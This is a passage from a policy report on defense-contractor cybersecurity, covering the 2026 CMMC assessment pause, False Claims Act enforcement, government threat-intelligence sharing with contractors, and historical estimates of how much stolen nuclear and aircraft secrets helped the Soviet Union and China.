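Much of the difference probably comes from what each agency counted. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* separates three costs: the assessment, preparing evidence for it, and fixing whatever falls short. The department's estimate covers assessments. The larger number is about five times the upper limit of that estimate, so it probably also includes a good deal of security work.

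Large contractors can recover these costs by raising their prices. Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official who worked on the program, predicted that they would "pass it on to the government," according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). Small companies have a harder time because they must pay before they know whether they will win the contract.

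### The suspension

On July 13, 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to begin, the department suspended the second phase and set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said it did so because compliance cost too much, there were too few assessors, and the timelines were too complex (MeriTalk, *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, 2026). She said these problems were driving new companies and small businesses away from defense contracts when the department wanted more suppliers. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes her memo, which called the program "structurally incompatible" with a rapid expansion of the industrial base.

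SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that Davies later also said CMMC should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments that describe a company at a single moment. A company that passes in March can let its defenses lapse by June and keep its certificate for almost three years. But a self-assessment has the same limitation, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

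The suspension did not change the underlying rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told its clients that contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report incidents within 72 hours, post their scores and affirm their compliance every year. The department said it would continue some of its own assessments. On September 3, another memo directed contracting officers to remove outside assessment requirements from contracts but keep the self-assessments.

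### The defenders' reply

Katie Arrington led CMMC in its early years and later served as the department's chief information officer. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), she opposes loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on the program, wrote to the task force that CMMC's reliance on private assessors was "the converse of bureaucracy." But it also supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

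Both have a stake in CMMC, but a simpler argument does not depend on their credibility. The 110 requirements have applied to contractors for years. When the department pauses outside assessments, a company that already meets the requirements saves the assessor's fee and the cost of preparing evidence. A company that never met them can also put off the security work it owes, so the pause may save the most money for the companies with the weakest security. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) distinguishes self-assessments from independent checks and argues that the government needs confidence that contractors are protecting its information.

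Companies' answers to the task force give this argument some support. Davies said the department had received more than 1,100 responses and that over half favored the pause. In October, Federal News Network reported on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of that reporting by the security vendor Hive Systems, respondents often complained about the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation, and about not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments. Much of the reported burden therefore comes from requirements that the suspension did not affect. However, the respondents were self-selected, and small firms that had already given up on defense work may not have responded.

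Some companies are going ahead with certification anyway. MeriTalk (2026) reported on a summer 2026 survey of defense companies by Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors. In the survey, 78.2 percent of companies already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor or were still working toward certification. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. These figures probably overstate the industry's interest in certification, since companies that answer an assessor's survey are likely to be more interested than most. They still show that a prime contractor can require an outside assessment when the government does not.

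### The task force and the problem of over-marking

Davies promised to publish the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop. Its known conclusions come mainly from press coverage. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described short- and medium-term steps the task force had outlined, including more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and clearer explanations of which computer systems a company has to protect. The task force also raised the possibility of giving credit for work under other security standards and restarting outside assessments on a narrower scale.

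Another option is to adopt the 2024 revision of NIST SP 800-171. CMMC still uses the previous revision, from 2020. Officials responsible for training assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after a rule change.

Marking determines who has to comply. If an agency or a prime contractor labels a whole package of drawings as CUI when only two qualify, every supplier that receives the package must secure the systems that hold it. According to Secureframe (2026), several industry groups told the department that poor marking had led prime contractors to impose CMMC on subcontractors that would never handle CUI. One of the groups, the Professional Services Council, still wanted the department to "improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements."

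MeriTalk reported that small contractors made the same complaint to a House Small Business subcommittee on November 18, 2026. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, said he was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any fixes. That is nearly $40,000 per worker. He said the task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do more than anything else to reduce the number of companies facing such costs.

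Allison Giddens, a co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, said she sends parts to specialists for work such as heat treatment, and they need the engineering drawings. The government often tells her to share only what a supplier needs, but she can't black out part of a drawing without removing details the supplier depends on. Better marking would not solve this problem if the drawing really is sensitive. Giddens wanted a way for subcontractors to ask the government directly whether a document was controlled unclassified information (CUI) and get an answer by a fixed deadline.

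Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own protected networks. The department had begun testing one for small companies, with 75 participants in July 2025. A shared workspace could spread the cost of good security across many firms, but it would also store their files together, so a single break-in could expose them all. It also would not protect the printed drawings that machinists often work from.

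At the time of the hearing, outside assessments remained suspended. The department had not adopted the task force's proposals or set a date for restarting the second phase. A separate proposal, which federal officials updated in June 2026, would extend requirements based on NIST SP 800-171 to companies that handle CUI for any federal agency. If it takes effect, a supplier that leaves defense work to escape the rules may face similar ones when working for other agencies.

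### Enforcement through the False Claims Act

Without outside assessments, the department relies heavily on the threat of a lawsuit. The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government. "Knowingly" includes acting with reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive cannot safely sign an affirmation without checking whether it is true. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money. The Justice Department has used the law against false statements about cybersecurity under an initiative it began in 2021.

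In the largest recent example, the spacesuit maker ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed on November 3, 2026, to pay $13 million over work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies billed for work while knowing they had not met the security requirements in their contracts. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the government did not point to any specific cyberattack or data breach.

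According to the government, the companies lacked security plans for much of that time, left required protections incomplete and kept defense information with a cloud provider without making sure the provider met the federal standard. Consultants told them in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that dozens of the required protections were missing. Those findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21. A score of −59 is 169 points below the maximum of 110, and each missing requirement deducts at most five points, so at least 34 requirements would have been missing. The companies admitted no liability.

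ILC's former director of cybersecurity brought the case and will receive $2.35 million. A director of cybersecurity sees evidence every day that an assessor would see once in three years, and the law gives that person a strong reason to come forward. But this kind of enforcement is slow, and eight years passed between the first consultant's warning and the settlement. It also depends on finding a knowing falsehood, so it offers little protection against a company that honestly misunderstands its own network. The posting rule also didn't set a passing score, so a company that truthfully reported −59 would have had a serious contractual problem but would not have lied about its score.

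Holland & Knight argues that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk because they will no longer have an outside assessor's report to support their affirmations. Law firms earn money by advising on such risks, but the reasoning is sound, so a careful company may still want to pay for an assessment the government no longer requires.

### Do compliant companies lose less?

There is little evidence that companies that follow these rules lose less to state adversaries, which is the most important claim about the rules. GAO's 2026 review examined whether the department had planned the program well, not whether certified companies suffered fewer thefts. The department had developed measures of the program's results after GAO recommended them in 2021, but the 2026 review does not report any results from them. In July 2026, the department was still asking industry which requirements worked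 best in practice and whether self-assessments improved security at all.

The rules might help prevent intrusions like the one at the Australian supplier. Hackers entered through poorly maintained software, and one of the 110 requirements is to find and correct software flaws promptly. The intruder at Lockheed Martin, by contrast, had working credentials, and the company's analysts limited the damage. An assessor can confirm that a company monitors its network, but would find it harder to measure how good its analysts are.

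The 110 requirements are also a general baseline. The standards agency wrote a separate set of 35 enhanced requirements to deal with advanced persistent threats. CMMC applies 24 of them, and only at Level 3, which the department expected fewer than 1 percent of contractors to need. Most contractors could therefore comply with every rule that applies to them without adopting the protections designed for the most capable state hackers. The suspension also covers Level 3 assessments.

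Counting reported thefts would not settle whether compliance works, because companies with good logs discover more intrusions to report. Large contractors probably have both better security and more determined attackers, which could make compliance look useless or even harmful.

The department could learn more by randomly assigning some contractors to early outside assessments, then testing their defenses and those of the other contractors in the same way. The planned phases would have been a good opportunity for such a trial, and a narrower restart could still provide one.

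## Sharing threat intelligence with contractors

A contractor can meet all 110 security requirements without knowing which hackers are after it or which internet addresses they use. The government may know, because its intelligence agencies watch foreign hackers and earlier victims have reported them. Since 2007, the Department of Defense and other agencies have tried several ways to share this information with contractors before the next theft.

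They mostly share indicators, which are technical details that help identify an attack. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot* (2012) lists five types: internet addresses, domain names, email headers, files, and strings (distinctive identifiers that recur in an attack). A report on one malicious email might include the sender, the subject line, a digital fingerprint of the attachment, and the domain the attachment contacts when opened. Another company can then search its own records for the same details.

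### The voluntary program

The Defense Department shares threat intelligence with contractors mainly through the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, which covers their unclassified networks. The program grew out of a pilot that began in 2007 and 2008, and the department established it by rule in May 2012.

A company applies through a website called DIBNet. According to the Department of Defense (2024) in its revision of the program's rules, officials show the company the Framework Agreement, the standard contract that governs the exchange, only after confirming that it is eligible. One commenter asked the department to publish the agreement so that companies could tell in advance whether they could meet its terms, but the department pointed to its public fact sheets instead. A company that relies on an outside security firm can sign an amendment that gives the firm access to the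 government's information.

Contracts require companies to report certain hacking incidents. Participants can also volunteer information the requirement does not cover, such as an attempted break-in that exposed no defense information. The department expected an average participant to send five voluntary reports a year and spend two hours on each.

The Defense Cyber Crime Center receives both kinds of report. Its analysts send back written products that describe the threat, list its indicators and suggest defenses. Companies can download these as documents or have their own software collect the data. They can also get malware analysis, attend quarterly meetings and talk with the center's analysts. Those with the right clearances and secure equipment can receive classified details as well. The government charges no fee for any of this.

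Competitors take part in the same program, so a company needs to know that its report won't reach a rival with its name attached. The center removes victims' identities before it sends its own reports to other companies and agencies. The department also has special handling procedures for trade secrets, details of a company's security weaknesses, and anything that could affect a future contract competition. But removing the identities kept the Transportation Command from recognizing its own contractors in the center's reports.

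### Who takes part

The department has widened eligibility twice since 2012.

| Rule | Who could join | Estimated number eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cleared contractors able to safeguard classified information | 2,650 |
| 2015 | All cleared contractors | 8,500, rising to 12,000 by 2022 |
| 2024 | Any contractor with covered defense information on its own unclassified systems | Up to 80,000 |

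The Department of Defense (2016) finalized the first expansion in the same rule as mandatory incident reporting. The second expansion removed the facility clearance requirement. Officials noted that smaller contractors have less to spend on security and may give hackers a way to reach important information.

About 1,000 companies belonged to the program when the 2024 rule came out, roughly 8 percent of the contractors eligible under the old rule and a little over 1 percent of the 80,000 eligible under the new one. The second percentage may be too low, because the 80,000 includes every contractor that might have the reporting clause in a contract, and some of them hold no covered information.

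Ineligible companies sent 45 percent of the 266 applications in 2022, up from 10 percent of the 80 applications in 2016. The department expected about 800 new participants a year until membership reached 8,000 in the ninth year. That forecast looks optimistic even with the growing interest, because 800 is three times the total number of applications in 2022. With 8,000 members, nine in ten eligible companies would still be outside the program. Low participation is a common weakness of voluntary arrangements, and Mitch and colleagues rated voluntary collaboration lowest for security among the four approaches they compared for AI developers.

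Growth on that scale would also require many more analysts. If 8,000 participants sent five reports each, the center would receive 40,000 a year. The department estimated two hours of work per report, or full-time work for about 40 people. It put the labor cost at $4.1 million a year, on top of $5.1 million to maintain the system that stores the reports.

The 2024 rule excluded companies that hold no covered information, even if the military would need their support in a crisis. When a commenter asked the department to admit them, officials replied that they would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies. Some of the airlines in the Senate's Transportation Command inquiry could be among the excluded companies.

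### Secret signatures at the internet provider

Some of the best indicators come from the National Security Agency's spying on foreign hackers. If hackers discover that the NSA knows one of their domains, they can switch to another and may work out how the agency found the first. In May 2011, the Pentagon began a trial in which it shared such indicators with the contractors' internet providers rather than with every contractor.

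In a test with the NSA, three Internet carriers (AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink) filtered traffic for 15 defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011). Benton Institute's *NSA allies with Internet carriers to thwart cyber attacks against defense firms* describes the test as a voluntary trial.

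The providers used signatures, pieces of code that automatically recognize a known threat, to block lookups of malicious domains and to quarantine infected emails before they reached the contractor. A computer normally has to look up a domain's numerical address before connecting to it, so blocking the lookup can cut off an infected machine from the hacker who controls it.

The government did not monitor the contractors' networks directly. Under the rules for a successor pilot in January 2012, a provider that detected a threat notified the contractor. The provider could tell the government only if the contractor agreed, and even then it would report little more than that an incident had occurred.

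Neither filter was designed to stop an intruder who logs in with working credentials, as someone did at Lockheed in the month the pilot began. But that August, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and provided "hundreds of signatures we wouldn’t previously have seen" (Miles 2011, *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*). About 20 companies were taking part by then.

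### The evaluation and the NSA's reply

The Pentagon commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to study the pilot. It shared the study with Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from a Washington Post article.

The pilot detected 52 incidents of malicious activity, only two of them through the NSA's data, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). A study described in Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* found that the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages. In many cases, they stopped only threats that the companies could have blocked themselves.

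Lynn's count of hundreds of stopped intrusions is hard to reconcile with the study's 52 incidents. One incident can involve many blocked emails, and Lynn may have included attempts that the companies' own defenses would also have stopped. The public does not know how the researchers defined an incident or whether they compared the participants with similar companies outside the pilot.

The data still had some value, because either of the two detections out of 52 could have prevented a major theft. The known participants were also mostly large firms that could afford their own security teams, and the researchers thought that companies with weaker defenses could benefit more. They also concluded that internet providers could be trusted with NSA secrets, which had been one of the main doubts about the design.

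General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, accepted part of the criticism. Defense Daily reported that he told a House panel in March 2012 that some early results "were not much different" from what companies could get on their own, and that he blamed the government. He said the agency had since solved the problem and that companies that had been less favorable had rejoined the pilot. Their return suggests the service had improved, but it does not show how many more attacks the NSA's data caught.

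At a hearing that month, Representative Mike Conaway asked how officials knew that companies did not already have the information the government was keeping secret. Alexander replied that he could answer more easily in a classified setting, according to a U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Department of Homeland Security took over dealings with the providers in early 2012. In February 2013, President Obama ordered the department to expand the program from defense contractors to all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, which include energy, transportation and health care. The expanded program became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. That year, GAO concluded that the communications sector could use features of the Defense Department's pilots.

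The program expanded slowly. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014), 40 organizations were taking part by May 2014. Two months earlier, the program had reached only the defense, energy and communications sectors. Only two providers were operating, and no others had joined since DHS took full responsibility for the program in 2013.

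Secrecy caused part of the delay. The government could give providers information classified as high as Top Secret, so providers needed cleared staff, secure facilities and approved computer systems. Checking these could take eight months, and the department had few experts to do it. Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most did not yet meet these requirements.

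The department also relied on providers to find customers. A provider with few customers had little reason to pay for the required security, and because there were few providers, potential customers had little choice.

The department sent out 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, but one provider told the inspector general that some were redundant and that most were unclassified and available from other sources. Government analysts had to review the indicators by hand and had no way to check whether one was accurate or unique to the program. The department agreed to develop an automated system.

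### The NSA's free services

The NSA now also works with contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free services to companies that have a Defense Department contract or handle the department's nonpublic information. Companies don't need a clearance to enroll.

One service filters domain lookups, much as the 2011 pilot did. It takes little work after setup, so it may suit a small firm better than a list of indicators that someone has to search for.

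The center also scans companies' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. The Australian supplier might have learned from such a scan about the poorly maintained software that let an intruder in. Companies can also exchange information directly with NSA analysts, who may recognize an attacker from a few technical details that mean little to the victim.

The number of blocked lookups is a poor measure of how many thefts such a service prevents. One infected computer may look up the same domain thousands of times a day, and each blocked lookup can add to the count. Some of the blocked domains belong to ordinary criminals, and a commercial filter might have blocked those anyway. The count also leaves out hackers who used domains that nobody had identified as malicious.

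Enrollment figures have a similar weakness, because a company may enroll without protecting all its computers. The NSA puts the defense industrial base at more than 100,000 companies, so even 1,000 enrolled companies would be less than 1 percent of it. A more useful measure would be how many attacks a company would have missed without the government's data, which was reported from the Carnegie Mellon study.

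### Recurring obstacles

#### Secrecy and speed

Classification forces agencies to choose between protecting an indicator and getting it to the companies that need it. If they share it only with cleared companies, most suppliers don't receive it. Agencies can sometimes remove the details of how they learned about a threat and release the indicator as unclassified. But the complaint about Enhanced Cybersecurity Services suggests that the indicators easiest to release may also be the ones companies can already get elsewhere.

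Reviews also take time, and a hacker can register a new domain in minutes. Secureframe, a compliance software vendor, cites a description of the early days of government sharing by Morgan Adamski, a former head of the NSA's center. Secureframe argues that agencies had the knowledge but were too slow to share it, that many companies could not receive it, and that others had no tools to use it.

AI may shorten the time a company has to act on a warning. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (July 2026) warned that advanced models can combine several minor software flaws into a serious attack. A company that fixes only the flaws ranked as severe could therefore remain vulnerable, and periodic scans may find the minor ones too late.

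#### Fear of liability

Many vendors worry that if they share details of an attack, customers will sue or the news will damage their reputation, according to Charles Herring, a co-founder of the security company WitFoo. He told Cybersecurity Dive that they also worry law enforcement will subpoena more data.

Congress tried to reduce such fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators if they follow its procedures, which include removing personal information not directly related to the threat. Separate laws protect certain defense contractors when they make required incident reports, so the 2015 act matters most for voluntary sharing.

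The act's protections lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored them that November only through January 30, 2026. A company's lawyers should therefore confirm that the act is in force before the company relies on it.

#### Companies that cannot act

Even a timely warning is of little use to a company with nobody to read it. During the 2024 rulemaking, one commenter suggested adding an "impact statement" to information for uncleared companies so that they would understand why it mattered. The department described its existing rules for handling information but did not adopt the suggestion. It said it was working on threat information better suited to companies with different levels of skill.

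The program also lacked access to companies' certification levels and assessment scores, so its staff could not use them to find, for example, companies that keep no logs and would struggle to search for an indicator. Keeping the scores separate may reassure companies that asking for help won't affect their contracts, but it makes it harder to tailor advice to each company.

In 2012, Madelyn Creedon, a senior Pentagon official, told the House panel that companies in the internet provider pilot would "turn around and provide protections to the rest of the industrial base." The Internet Security Alliance's 2026 paper raises the concern that large contractors cannot replace the cybersecurity of thousands of suppliers. The alliance, whose chairman is the security chief of the defense contractor Leidos, discussed giving small cleared companies subsidized or shared access to AI security tools.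 It also called for a clearinghouse for AI-related threats that would collect companies' reports and send usable information back to them. Large contractors have their own reason to want the government to pay for this, because a theft from a supplier can expose their designs too.

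## Estimating what stolen secrets were worth to the thief

How much an owner should spend on vetting, inspections and threat warnings depends partly on what an adversary would gain from a theft. The amount of data taken does not measure that gain, because a thief may be unable to use a file or may already know what it contains.

### Comparing with a world without the theft

A better estimate compares what the adversary built, and when, with what it would have built without the stolen secrets. What it would have built is always a judgment, which depends on what else the adversary had or lacked, including materials, machines, test data, skilled people and information from lawful sources.

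The slowest of these inputs limits how much time a theft can save. Suppose a country designs a weapon while producing the material for it, and a theft would cut the design time from five years to two.

| Time needed for the material | Finished without the theft | Finished with the theft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | After 5 years | After 2 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | After 5 years | After 4 years | 1 year |
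| 6 years | After 6 years | After 6 years | None |

If the material takes six years to obtain, the stolen design saves the scientists three years of work, but the weapon is not ready any sooner. The theft may still save money, lower the risk that the design fails, or help the thief defeat the owner's version of the weapon.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years after the first American test. The bomb copied the American plutonium design, which Fuchs and Hall had both given to the Soviets. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet program one to two years.

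David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, a history of the Soviet program, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952. His dates imply that espionage saved between 16 months and a little over three years. A 1995 summary of his book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York puts the saving at "months or even years."

Holloway's estimate depends heavily on the quality of Soviet scientists. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he says two of them calculated, before the German invasion of 1941, that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of nuclear material. People with that knowledge could understand and check stolen reports. But according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Soviet nuclear physics before the war "was not very strong." If so, the program may have gained more from the spies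 than Holloway thinks.

The Soviet Union was slow to use some of the information it stole. In October 1941, a spy in London supplied a British report that said an atomic bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders did not act on it at first, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet bomb program's scientific director, first saw the report in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima.

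#### How much did uranium matter?

In August 1945, Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough uranium. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany the next year. By 1951, the program involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it. Soviet scientists had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945. According to one of them, Yulii Khariton, Kurchatov said this find saved a year on their first experimental reactor.

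If the uranium supply limited how fast the Soviets could build a bomb, a finished design would have saved them less time than it seems, but it also made the shortage easier to overcome. A gun-type bomb needs uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium. Reactors can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, but a plutonium bomb requires the more difficult design that Fuchs and Hall supplied. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that the uranium-235 route would have been slower and more expensive for the Soviets because their ore was poor.

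Gordin also questions whether spying saved any time. Soviet scientists checked the stolen data laboriously because it might have been a deception. They could also read the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that the US government published days after Hiroshima. It left out the bomb's design but described the main methods of producing the bomb's fissile material. Even so, Gordin accepts that espionage removed a great deal of uncertainty. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so the spies probably saved the Soviets at least some time.

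#### The American forecast

On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). The forecast was nearly four years too late, but espionage does not explain the whole error.

CIA analysts relied on prewar geological surveys that showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. They judged that the shortage canceled out any advantage from espionage or captured German scientists. In early 1947, an informant reported that a German factory was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, and the agency later traced shipments to a Soviet uranium plant. That was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the surveys suggested was possible, but the analysts trusted the surveys. British intelligence, which also relied on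 estimates of the uranium supply, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

Asking what else the thief lacks therefore helps only if the answer is right. The CIA analysts reasoned sensibly about the bottleneck but badly underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could get.

### Chinese warheads

Historians can check claims about the Soviet bomb against Russian documents and the recollections of people who built it. China has released much less about its warheads, and American estimates of what it gained from the secrets of the W-88 and other weapons differ widely.

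#### The Cox Report

The most alarming estimate came in May 1999 from a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox. The committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, which saved it "years of effort and resources" and kept it from pursuing dead ends. According to the report's overview, reproduced by the Arms Control Association, the secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own."

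The committee's main evidence for the time saved was the small number of Chinese nuclear tests. Designers learn from tests how to make warheads smaller and lighter, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) explains. China conducted 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. The committee argued that 45 tests were too few for China to have developed advanced warheads on its own.

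The numbers are weaker evidence for that argument than they appear. Countries test for many reasons, and the United States developed far more types of warhead than China did. Skilled designers may also need fewer tests. The committee admitted that it did not know how skilled China's designers were or how much information China had taken, and it said both gaps made the speed-up hard to assess.

#### The intelligence agencies' assessment

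A month earlier, the intelligence agencies had published a more cautious view. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), their team included weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and a panel of outside experts reviewed the result and agreed with it.

The team concluded that stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping it choose promising approaches and avoid poor ones, but did not say by how many years. The Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* shows that the team could not separate the contribution of espionage from that of published research, contacts with foreign scientists, leaks to the press and China's own work. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999), "We can’t determine how much they got." The team thought China had more likely used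 the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

The team also found that China had not yet deployed any new nuclear weapon as a result. President Clinton had said two weeks earlier that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

#### The Stanford critique

In December 1999, four specialists working with Stanford University went further in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), finding no evidence for the claim that China had saved years. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the chapter on warheads, said experts believed that the Chinese device most often compared to the W-88 was larger and "not even remotely a copy." He thought China was extremely unlikely to be able to reproduce a warhead from partial information without drawings.

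Panofsky also doubted that the computer codes Wen Ho Lee copied would have helped China much. Such codes contain many values that designers have adjusted to fit particular weapons and tests, so they can mislead someone working on a different design. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes.

China's neutron bomb supports the critics' argument that stolen information may have little military effect. The Cox Committee said China had stolen information on this weapon, which kills mainly with radiation, and had later tested one. But China never deployed it. NDU Press (2015) reports that after the successful test in September 1988, Chinese weapons scientists put the design in what one of them called the "technology reserve."

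#### Weighing the three accounts

The intelligence agencies' assessment deserves the most weight, because the people who wrote it could see the classified evidence and some of them had designed warheads. Some also worked for laboratories that had an interest in playing down the loss, but the outside panel provided a partial check. The Stanford paper had to rely on unclassified evidence. It showed that the Cox Committee had not proved its claim that the stolen secrets saved China years of work, but it could not show that they saved China no time.

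The best argument that China benefited greatly is that it had few nuclear tests left. It carried out a series of tests between 1992 and 1996 and then signed the treaty banning them, so information that helped its designers avoid a bad approach could have been very valuable. But the public record does not show how many tests the stolen information saved, if any.

China's later buildup has revived the dispute. American officials estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 by 2025, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). China also plans to put several warheads on some of its missiles, which requires small warheads. Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2023) attribute much of China's progress to espionage. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that one Chinese warhead could be a version of the W-88, at least in its second stage,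 which produces most of the explosion.

In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang uses new Chinese sources to show that China can make smaller, lighter warheads than some analysts had thought. Either stolen information or good Chinese designers could explain this. The growth in China's warhead numbers is weaker evidence of what the theft was worth, because it also required nuclear material, missiles and a political decision to expand, and it came more than 20 years after the suspected W-88 leak.

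### Chinese aircraft

China's Y-20 transport looks much like the American C-17, and its J-35 stealth fighter looks much like the F-35. Since Chinese hackers took data on both American planes, the stolen files may well have helped China design its own.

But a similar shape does not show how much the stolen secrets helped. Engineers who face the same problem often arrive at similar designs. The Soviet Il-76 transport, for example, has a high wing, four engines and a T-shaped tail, like the C-17 and the Y-20. Anyone can also study the outside of an airplane in photographs. The J-35 differs visibly from the F-35, with two engines instead of one. China had already begun its large transport program when Su Bin's group was picking out C-17 files in 2010, so the files could have improved the Y-20 but were not the reason China started the program.

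The engines are a better test of what the files were worth, because copying an aircraft's shape does not provide a working engine. The Y-20 entered service in 2016 with Russian engines, and the prototype that led to the J-35 also flew with them. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli said that Chinese industry still lagged in jet engines and aerospace software, and that an earlier carrier fighter, the J-15, had suffered from similar problems. China had based the J-15 on a Soviet prototype it acquired from Ukraine, so its engineers had a whole aircraft to examine as well as data.

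Turbine blades help show why a stolen secret's value to the thief is hard to estimate. They spin in gas hot enough to melt the metal they are made of, so manufacturers cast them with tiny cooling passages inside. A stolen drawing can give a blade's dimensions but may not explain how to control the casting so that thousands of blades come out without hidden flaws.

Since 2019, China has flown the Y-20 with Chinese engines and moved its J-20 stealth fighter from Russian engines to Chinese ones. In September 2025, it released video of a J-35 taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. But it has not published enough to show how long the new engines last or how well the J-35's sensors and software work together.

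F-35 data also has uses besides building a similar plane. The radar details among the stolen files could help China design a jammer, which does not require a good jet engine. A country that never built an equal fighter could still benefit a great deal from knowing the weaknesses of its opponent's.

### Why complex weapons resist copying

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), an article in *International Security*, offers a general explanation for China's trouble with aircraft. It argues that the advantage a lagging country gets from borrowing the leader's research has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. Scholars often assume that this "advantage of backwardness" lets such a country catch up cheaply.

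Their argument starts with how the parts of a modern weapon affect one another. Changing a fighter's engine can alter the aircraft's weight, its heat and how easily radar can detect it. The Gillis wrote in War on the Rocks that small errors can therefore make the whole aircraft fail or expose it to enemy defenses. They give the example of an engine with a 0.1 percent chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

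Engineers find such errors through years of testing. As they test, they learn which tolerances matter, which suppliers are reliable and what a strange vibration probably means. Much of this stays unwritten, and no single person knows all of it. A thief who copies the final drawings gets the results of that learning but can't fix what goes wrong. To use the drawings well, the thief's country needs similar laboratories, suppliers and experienced teams, and building those offsets much of what the theft saved.

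In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the brothers said that industrial espionage and reverse engineering bring much less advantage than they once did. They pointed out that before the First World War, Germany responded to Britain's revolutionary battleship, the *Dreadnought*, by building comparable ships within a few years. China, by contrast, was still struggling to match American stealth fighters despite its access to foreign technology and stolen data.

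#### Objections

The article soon led to a published exchange (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, in *Correspondence*). One weakness of the article is its choice of cases. Imperial Germany was already a leading industrial power with advanced steelworks and shipyards, while China began its stealth program far behind the United States. Germany's faster success could reflect its starting point as much as the simplicity of battleships.

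China's progress since 2019 is another problem for the argument. The title said China had not caught up "yet," and the existence of a gap in 2019 does not show how long it will last. China may also not need to match the F-35. A somewhat worse fighter could be good enough if China can build many and fly them close to home.

Unwritten skill can also move with people. Noshir Gowadia, the former B-2 engineer, went to China and helped design a missile nozzle, so his customers got his judgment as well as his knowledge. China's talent programs openly recruit experienced scientists. One engineer cannot bring everything a large team knows, but he can answer questions about things a stolen drawing doesn't show.

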